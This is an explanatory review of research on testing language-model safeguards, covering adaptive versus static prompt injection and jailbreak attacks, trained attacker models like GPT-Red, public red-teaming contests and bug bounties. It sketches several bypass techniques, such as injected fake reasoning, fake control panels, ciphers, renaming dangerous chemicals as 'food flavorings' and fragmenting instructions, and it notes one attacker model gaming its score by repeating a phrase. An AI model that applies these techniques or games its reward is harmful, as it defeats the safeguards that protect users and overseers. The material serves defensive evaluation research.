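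Chatbot defences showed a similar problem in 2024. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences for a small Llama 3 model against experienced red teamers, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could send as many messages as they liked. Against three of the defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, CYGNET, it was 70.4%, while CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. CYGNET also resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defences but resisted people worse.

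That comparison isn't purely between static and adaptive attacks. Some of the automated methods also revised their prompts, and the human attackers had the advantage of a longer conversation.

### Propose, score, revise

An adaptive attacker works in a loop. It proposes an attack, tries it on the defended system, scores how close it came, and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that most successful attacks on language models have this structure, whether a person or a program carries them out. They used four families of attack:

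- Gradient attacks calculate which small changes to the text would make a forbidden answer more likely. They require access to the model's internals and are still unreliable on language models.
- Reinforcement learning attacks use an attacker model that practises. In this study, it had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each example, and the researchers updated its weights to favour whatever had scored well. OpenAI's GPT-Red belongs to this family.
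- Search attacks leave the attacker model's weights alone. One model writes variations on earlier attempts, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and the best and most varied attempts go back to the first model. The search could query the target up to 800 times.
- Human attackers do the same with their own judgement. The researchers ran an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

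If the score shows only whether an attack succeeded, an attacker that never succeeds can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search attack therefore also received the target's written output. But an attacker can game a detailed score. Against one defence, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to score well by repeating a phrase many times, and those scores didn't show whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out tricks like this.

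### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Most of the researchers behind the attacks work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the team later presented the study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

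Three of the defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time. Of the reinforcement learning attacks, 98% succeeded against the third defence, which is meant to stop jailbreaks.

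Another three defences train the model to resist attacks. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Four more defences use a separate detector to screen for attacks. The search attack beat three of them over 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

The last two defences depend on a secret. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from something the agent read. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the researchers gave it a full description of the defence, it produced instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

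The results behind these headline numbers differ greatly between models. The table shows the share of AgentDojo cases in which Nasr and colleagues found that an attack succeeded, for two models with and without some of the defences.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
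| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time, even with no defence. Someone who tested this model only with Spotlighting could have wrongly credited Spotlighting for those failures. The static test also did not show that Spotlighting helped against the search attack, cutting its success rate from 75% to 47%. PIGuard looks like the strongest defence for Gemini, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

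The contest results also need care, because the participants together were a much stronger attacker than almost any of them alone. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, people succeeded on all 29 and the search attack on 69%. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and most individual submissions failed. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

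The 12 defences aren't a fair sample of all defences, either. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted material, because a planted instruction can't then add a step. They note that such agents can do only a limited range of tasks.

### Learning or just trying again

An adaptive attacker gets many attempts, and with enough attempts even an attacker that learned nothing from its failures would succeed against some models by chance. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, comes closest to separating the effect of adaptation from that of repeated attempts. It has 21 scenarios, such as one in which the attacker tries to trick an expense reviewer into approving a claim. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up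 to 15 rounds. The attacker kept its memory of all earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each round.

If the researchers had stopped after the first round, they would have measured success rates of 0% against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The conference abstract of Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

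A rough calculation suggests that luck doesn't explain all of this. The first-round figures amount to about 3 successes in 945 contests, or 0.32%. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would succeed in

$$1 - (1 - 0.0032)^{15} \approx 4.7\%$$

of contests, and the actual figure was 11.4%. Three successes are too few to rely on, but Jain and colleagues also ran a direct test on three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that had the same 15 attempts but no memory of them won none.

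The benchmark probably exaggerates the gap in attack success between one round and fifteen, because the researchers revised the scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed gradually. The defender also had no memory of the conversation, which helped the attacker. In another experiment, giving the defender that memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A defender without memory may still be realistic, depending on the product, because a real attacker can often open a new chat.

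An agent tested by the US government resisted known attacks much better than new ones written for it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran AgentDojo on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it.

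CAISI also repeated attacks aimed at five harmful actions 25 times each, without changing the attacks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would have raised the rate to nearly 100%. Evidently the agent resisted some of the actions almost every time, and an attacker who wanted one of those would have gained more by changing the attack than by repeating it.

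The gap between static and adaptive results is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on a range of defences. The average success rate was 20.1 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks on one small model (41.8%, up from 21.7%) and 11.5 points higher on another.

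### Adaptive tests can mislead too

An adaptive test can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the attacker is weak. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, describe the situation at Google DeepMind in November 2026. Static prompt injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks that people had written in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, these attacks were reused from the contest, so the low rate doesn't show how well people would do if they could practise on the new models.

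Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, a team of 16 AI agents that share notes and copy each other's best ideas. They tested it on 100 scenarios where the attacker tries to make the target use an unrelated tool. With three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, no attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 150 tries. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. An adaptive test using only the weaker attackers would have found no successful attacks.

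The attacker's job may have been easier in this test than it would be in reality. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and most of the unwanted actions were harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading, so they looked less suspicious. The choice of attacker model would presumably still matter against a fully defended product.

Sometimes an adaptive attacker never begins to adapt. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a new defence and describes an attempt to test it with an attack that learns from rewards. In most configurations the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers sensibly did not count this as evidence of robustness and claimed protection only against static attacks.

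Some defences may hold up because they don't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before sending it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. That's encouraging, but it is much easier for code to look for a secret the developer already knows than to recognise dangerous chemistry advice. Other systems enforce fixed rules about what an agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test these systems and notes that nobody yet knew whether they would survive a strong adaptive attacker.

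### Would a real attacker go to the trouble?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they say they didn't try to measure how hard each defence is to break. They call this standard practice in security, where designers assume that the attacker knows the system and has ample resources. They think a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware shouldn't count as secure. That seems the right standard for a researcher who claims that a defence is robust. But the study shows only that the defences can be broken, and a fraudster who meets a decent defence may look for a victim without one instead.

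Breaking these defences may not take many queries. When the study's search attack worked, the median number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. However, the attacker could see the target's responses and, for some defences, the detector's confidence score. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page normally can't watch a stranger's assistant read it. They could practise on their own copy of the same product, though it might not match the victim's set-up.

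People who defend computer networks have raised a similar objection for years. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who summarized the gap between research and practice as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detection systems, where outsiders can't see the model's internals and the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. This is a good objection to gradient attacks, but it is weaker against the contest because participants needed only a text box and patience.

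Evidence from the web so far supports the sceptics. Google searched an archive of public web pages for prompt injections and found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, who weren't copying the advanced methods in recent research. The archive doesn't include major social media sites or private email. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Security practitioners usually reply that attacks that are expensive today will become cheap. Google's researchers, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, wrote that attackers had begun to automate their work with AI agents, which lowers the cost, and that they expected more sophisticated attempts soon. Tests by Kurakin and colleagues support this when the defence stays the same. With a limit of 150 tries in both cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted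 73% of attacks when it was also the attacker and 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. An attacker could get that improvement just by switching to a newer model.

Attack methods also spread, so most attackers never have to invent one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest with more than 400 participants and 250,000 attempts, which produced at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. Some families of attack worked across many models and tasks, and attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones. Outside of testing, the security firm Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several web domains. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint took this as a sign of organised tooling, although it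 found no sophisticated campaign.

Attack techniques transfer between models better than exact copies of attacks do. When Jain and colleagues replayed winning attacks word for word, the attacks worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time on the other two. Timm and colleagues borrowed techniques instead, randomly combining 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, without learning from the target's replies. Finding a universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had deliberately excluded adaptive attacks.

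The price of an attack won't necessarily keep falling, because developers can raise it again. *SecPO* (2026) reports that a new training method raised the average cost of a successful adaptive attack from $5.92 to $34.90 and made success much rarer. The higher price might deter a prankster, but it's trivial for someone who expects to steal all the money in a company's bank account.

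## Can a trained attacker model stand in for human attackers?

Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker takes many hours of skilled work, and developers have to repeat it for every new model. A trained attacker model can do this work continuously. The evidence so far suggests that it can replace most people at finding words that achieve a given goal from a given position. But real attackers also choose the goal and the position, and the case for replacing people in making those choices is much weaker.

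The most ambitious example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. The training took roughly as much computing power as the equivalent stage for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run any developer has documented. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house but used its attacks to help train the three GPT-5.6 models, which are Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

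### Training by self-play

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models train at the same time. *GPT-Red* describes a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. The training system picks a task, such as making a PDF schedule for a children's sports camp, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks an insertion point, usually the output of one of the defender's tools, and a harmful goal, such as slipping a false payment instruction into the PDF.
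3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the attack. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules. A rejected attack earns no reward.
5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
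7. Training adjusts both models to favour whatever earned a reward.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise learn to resist attacks by ignoring everything it reads. The variety of defenders also matters, because in early experiments with only one, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. The attacker OpenAI trained against nine defenders found attacks suited to each, and these didn't always work on the others.

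GPT-Red's first attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later, it learned to write text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, which the defender treated as its own. Fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy among human attackers in a 2025 contest. This is a modest sign that GPT-Red explores some of the same strategies as people, even though its training rewards successful attacks and not resemblance to human ones.

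### What the attacker can change and see

OpenAI tried to limit GPT-Red to changes that a realistic outsider could make. It can alter either one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files, such as one that holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It has a limited number of trial runs, and some tasks also restrict the length or format of the attack.

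GPT-Red's view of the target is less realistic. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it is about to alter. After a trial run, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the token probabilities, which show how likely the defender was to write each piece of text. These help GPT-Red tell an attack that nearly worked from one that had no chance.

A real attacker who plants an instruction on a web page normally sees none of this. Even an attacker who practises on their own copy of the product may not get token probabilities, because commercial services often withhold them. GPT-Red therefore has more information than most real attackers, but is more restricted in where it can attack.

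### The comparison with human attackers

OpenAI used the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public contest that CAISI also analysed, to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 contestants competed for a share of $40,000. In each of 41 scenarios, they wrote text to be inserted at a fixed point in material an AI agent would read. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an email about an urgent deadline as read, usually without the agent's reply revealing the attack. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

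OpenAI recreated the contest in-house with GPT-5.1 as the target. Its announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

This comparison probably exaggerates GPT-Red's advantage. The announcement describes the measure as a share of scenarios, but the paper calls it an average attack success rate, and the two measures can differ greatly when an attacker has many tries. The human figure may also come from replaying stored attacks. If so, people wrote many of those attacks for other models, since the contest's curated collection holds up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The contestants also had less time to attack GPT-5.1, which was added to the contest partway through.

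Some of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test and revise its attacks. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could test and revise. The human contestants could test their attacks too, but they had to do it by hand and divide their time among many models and scenarios.

An average also hides the best human attackers, whom developers should worry about more than the average contestant. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. One person wrote all 63 versions of the most widely successful attack, which presents the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. The attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

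Still, only a large correction would close a gap of more than six to one, so GPT-Red is very likely better than a typical contestant at this task. OpenAI adds that this doesn't make it better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

Both sides had advantages that real attackers usually lack. The contestants saw the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, and warn against using them to estimate how often real attacks happen.

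### A vending machine and ten data thefts

The test on the office vending machine built by Andon Labs was more realistic. GPT-Red had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It practised on a simulation, then attacked the live machine, using fake data to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three goals.

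This shows that an attack developed on a copy can work on the real system. But the copy closely matched the original, and GPT-Red could watch which tools the simulated agent used. A real thief would have to work out much of this alone. We also can't estimate from one vending machine how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

The ten data-theft scenarios were closer to a controlled experiment. GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leak private data. Each made three separate runs. They could choose which scenario to attack next and apply lessons from earlier ones. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

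The special training therefore seems to help most with hard targets, where testers need the most help. However, no people took part, and the agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model than the ones OpenAI most needs to test.

### When the same attacker trains and grades a model

GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injection much better than earlier OpenAI models. The table shows the main results from OpenAI's paper and announcement.

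| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections, typed into the chat (Sol only) | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Scenarios from the 2025 contest | GPT-Red | Under 4% |
| Attacks and tasks held out of training | Mainly automated attackers | 11% to almost 50% |
| Replayed attacks from the 2025 contest | People | 0% |

GPT-Red supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training and then helped to grade it. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection in general, or only that it has learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce.

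The defender also had the advantage of moving second. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 to resist its attacks. During the grading, GPT-Red could revise an attack after each failure, but it had never trained against the finished GPT-5.6. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues broke published defences by letting the attacker move second.

OpenAI took several precautions against this circularity. It measured how often GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It kept one dataset from each field, such as web search, and all agentic coding out of training. It also used scenarios and attacks from the contest, written by people outside the GPT-Red project.

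The held-out tests are the most informative. GPT-5.6 improved on them during training, so it didn't just memorise particular attacks. But its failure rates on them still ranged from 11% to almost 50%, far above its lowest rate of 0.05%. Some of these failures were grading errors, and OpenAI deliberately chose strong attacks. Even so, we shouldn't expect the 0.05% rate to hold in unfamiliar settings.

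Most of these precautions change the attack or the task but keep the same attacker. The human attacks are the main exception, and GPT-5.6 withstood all of them (an automated judge reported one success, but OpenAI found that the judge was mistaken). But OpenAI was replaying attacks that people had written for older models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, while it tested GPT-5.6 with roughly high reasoning.

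Replaying stored attacks can greatly underestimate how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that stored injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of 1,024 web tasks. When an attacker could revise them over up to 64 tries, the success rate rose to 65.23%.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios without the system-level protections that surround its products, and notes that this inflates the success rate compared with real attacks. The figure of under 4% may therefore overestimate how often GPT-Red would succeed against a complete product, though a different attacker might still succeed more often than that.

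New human attacks would be a better check, and they could be collected because Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, still runs it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes testing a new model in this contest arena and through a public bug bounty.

### Attackers that OpenAI didn't build

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Pennsylvania State University and Purdue University have since trained their own attacker against GPT-5.6. They began with an open model of only 4 billion parameters. When they trained it directly against Terra or Luna, it never succeeded.

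The attacker earned no rewards to learn from, like the one in *RAISED*. This kind of training compares several tries at the same task, so it needs at least one success and one failure. If each try succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a batch of $K$ tries contains both is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

Suppose $s$ is 1 in 10,000 and $K$ is 10. The result is about 0.1%, so almost every batch teaches the attacker nothing.

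Yin and colleagues solved this by training the attacker against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, each harder to attack than the last. They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt injection cases involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. With ten tries per case, the attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. With a single try, it succeeded in 69.6% against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. Without Luna as an intermediate step in training, the ten-try rate against Terra was only 1.6%.

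The attacker's methods also worked on models it had never trained against. It succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a later OpenAI model, while a standard stored attack never worked.

These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the tasks were different, Terra and Luna are the cheaper models, and Yin and colleagues used medium reasoning. But the rates are much higher than OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 would suggest, and the attacker was far smaller than GPT-Red. This is good evidence that resistance to one trained attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

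*Divide and Inject* (2026) tests a different method, which splits a malicious instruction into fragments for an agent to piece together. Against Luna, it succeeded 37.0% of the time in email, 7.4% in GitHub and never in Slack. The rates for GPT-5.1 were 66.7%, 44.4% and 37.0%. Luna is therefore more robust, but its robustness in one application doesn't carry over fully to another. The samples are probably small, since the rate for every individual goal is a multiple of one-ninth. GPT-Red's limit of one tool response would also rule out versions of this attack that spread the fragments over several messages.

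Jailbreaks provide another comparison, although GPT-Red has had less training on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best jailbreak found got past the safeguards on 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks. It stopped working after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Testers from the UK AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This shows that a huge automated search can leave important weaknesses for another team to find. It doesn't prove that people are better at finding jailbreaks, because the testers had unusual access, including the conversation monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies,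 and may have used automated tools themselves.

### Harms that nobody put on the list

Each of these prompt injection tests gave the attacker a goal. The contest fixed the scenario, the harmful action and where the attack would go, and OpenAI's training system does the same for GPT-Red. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that automated attackers often beat people in published comparisons because the threat model is fixed. This favors thorough searching, which programs can do faster and more cheaply than people. But an attacker that searches a list of harms can't easily identify one missing from the list.

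Gaikwad calls this problem the threat-model coverage gap, meaning the difference between the population a threat model describes and the population that interacts with the deployed system. If a developer in California lists the harms to test for, the list will probably reflect English, American law and the developer's own experience. A better attacker will test for the listed harms more thoroughly, but it won't add new harms to the list.

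Cryptography had a similar problem. For about two decades, academic researchers judged systems by the security of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that criminals exploited badly built systems, banks' setup mistakes, and weaknesses in human procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Later in the decade, researchers showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a device's calculations or by making its hardware fail, two kinds of attack that decades of better automated code-breaking had not produced.

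Gaikwad's examples from medicine are about who takes part in tests. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the results came mainly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it included, but it could not show how accurate the devices would be for anyone else.

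Gaikwad concludes that evaluations need people whose circumstances differ from the developers'. That seems right, but the history of cryptography only partly supports it. The new attacks appeared at the field's own leading conferences, so their discoverers weren't complete outsiders. Developers can also learn after release about harms they missed. Gaikwad accepts this, but points out that incident databases rely heavily on English-language news, so they will miss many harms elsewhere.

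A small experiment by Gaikwad supports the argument. It gave Llama 3.1 8B 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English requests produced an unsafe answer, but 35 of the 375 translated ones did (9.3%). The evidence is weak because the model is small and old, and another small model judged the answers. The statistical test also treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. Still, an English-only test would have found no unsafe answers from a model that probably had weaknesses in other languages, which limits how much such a result can prove.

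Gaikwad also says it would count against the argument if, for example, an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found harms specific to other countries as often as people who live there do. Nobody appears to have run that comparison with an attacker as strong as GPT-Red.

A coverage gap can also exist within a single language and country. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the goals that prompt injection tests use. In many tests, the attacker tries to make an agent do something unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password when the user wanted to schedule a payment. Gong and colleagues instead tried to make the agent do the requested task slightly wrong, for example by scheduling the payment for the wrong day.

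On AgentDojo, attacks with the usual goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.3% of cases within three tries. Attacks that aimed for a slightly wrong action succeeded in 32.4%, although the researchers hadn't adapted them to Sol. When the altered action had to be harmful in itself, the rate was 5.7%. The gap between the usual goals and the slightly wrong actions may be exaggerated because the researchers ran Sol with reasoning switched off. They also counted a slightly wrong action as a success if the agent merely requested it, while attacks with the usual goals had to change the simulated environment.

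Gong and colleagues used a language model to write both the new goals and the attacks. Automation can therefore help fill a coverage gap, but in this case people had to notice the gap first.

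## What happened when safeguards that had passed testing met the public?

AI developers can find attacks they didn't think of by paying outsiders to look for them. Software companies have long done this through bug bounties, and AI developers now run them for jailbreaks. Bounties attract people with varied methods, who have no reason to go easy on the product because they are paid for results.

Bounty hunters still have different goals from real attackers. A thief trying to break into one company's network will use any weakness that helps, however narrow, while a bounty hunter looks mainly for whatever wins the prize. If only a universal jailbreak qualifies, a trick that gets answers to two questions out of ten earns nothing. Anyone who could sell a jailbreak for more than the prize also has a reason not to take part.

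Anthropic has twice reported that paid testers found no universal jailbreak for a new set of safeguards, and both times outsiders got past its safeguards soon afterwards. The first time, in 2025, Anthropic had invited the public to try. The second time, in June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and the company took it offline for more than two weeks.

### A bounty and a public challenge

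Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first case, a set of safeguard classifiers. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, setting out what the model could discuss. The list allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then wrote many example requests and answers based on the list. Anthropic translated some into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results.

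A prototype of this system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the bounty. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten.

The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the new classifiers. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to attack it.

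| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Target | Strict prototype | Presumably the more practical version |
| Task | Ten forbidden questions | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Prize for a universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 | $20,000 |
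| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

Four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, all in the last two of its seven days. Anthropic decided that one of them, a team of two people, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the final answer, and it ruled that the other two weren't universal. The successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

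Deciding what counted as a universal jailbreak took some time. On February 9, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed every level but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic's final results, published four days later, included a universal jailbreak.

It's tempting to conclude that the public found in a week what paid testers had missed in two months. But one success is very little to go on. Suppose the bounty hunters had been exactly as likely as the public to find a universal jailbreak in any given hour, at a rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance that they would find none in 3,000 hours is

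$$e^{-3000/3700} \approx 0.44.$$

So the two results could have come from equally good crowds attacking equally strong systems. The calculation wrongly treats every hour as equally productive, since all the successes came at the end of the week. Still, a difference of one jailbreak is weak evidence of which crowd was better.

The public's task was probably easier. It had fewer questions, all on one subject, and a target that presumably refused less. An automated grader also told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage that real attackers lack. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

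The rewards also differed. If one person had won the bounty's full $15,000, that would have averaged about $5 for each hour participants worked. The public challenge eventually paid out $55,000, or about $15 an hour. It offered no cash for the first two days, so some people presumably took part for fun.

Anthropic gives 339 as both the number of people who attacked the system and the number who passed the first level, so the figure probably leaves out people who tried and failed the first level. Both groups were simulated attackers, since as far as anyone knows, nobody in either group wanted a chemical weapon.

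The challenge shows that the bounty's clean result applied only to one system under one set of rules. Extending that result to a later version would have been a mistake, even though the same company had built that version by the same method and it had scored well on an automated test.

### The next generation of classifiers

Anthropic used the weaknesses that testers found to redesign the system. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) explains that some attackers told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which makes the answer look harmless to a classifier that reads nothing else. Others scattered a harmful request through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it.

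The new system evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. In tests with human attackers, this change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it also increased computation by 50%. Anthropic therefore added a lightweight first check that scans the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The full system adds about 1% to computation.

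In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the system and no universal jailbreak. The hours alone aren't very reassuring, because even if universal jailbreaks turned up at the same rate as in the public challenge, 1,700 hours of testing would find none about 63% of the time. Finding only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is better evidence, since Anthropic says this was the lowest rate for any system it had tested.

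(This later account credits the universal jailbreak of 2025 to a "bug bounty", but the original announcement is clear that it came from the public challenge. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know how well the bounty worked.)

### What testers reported about Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. It restricted access to Mythos 5 because the model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

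Before the launch, an external bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, and other outside teams didn't find one either. One of those teams sent the model single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. Anthropic later put the total testing time at thousands of hours, counting work by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff.

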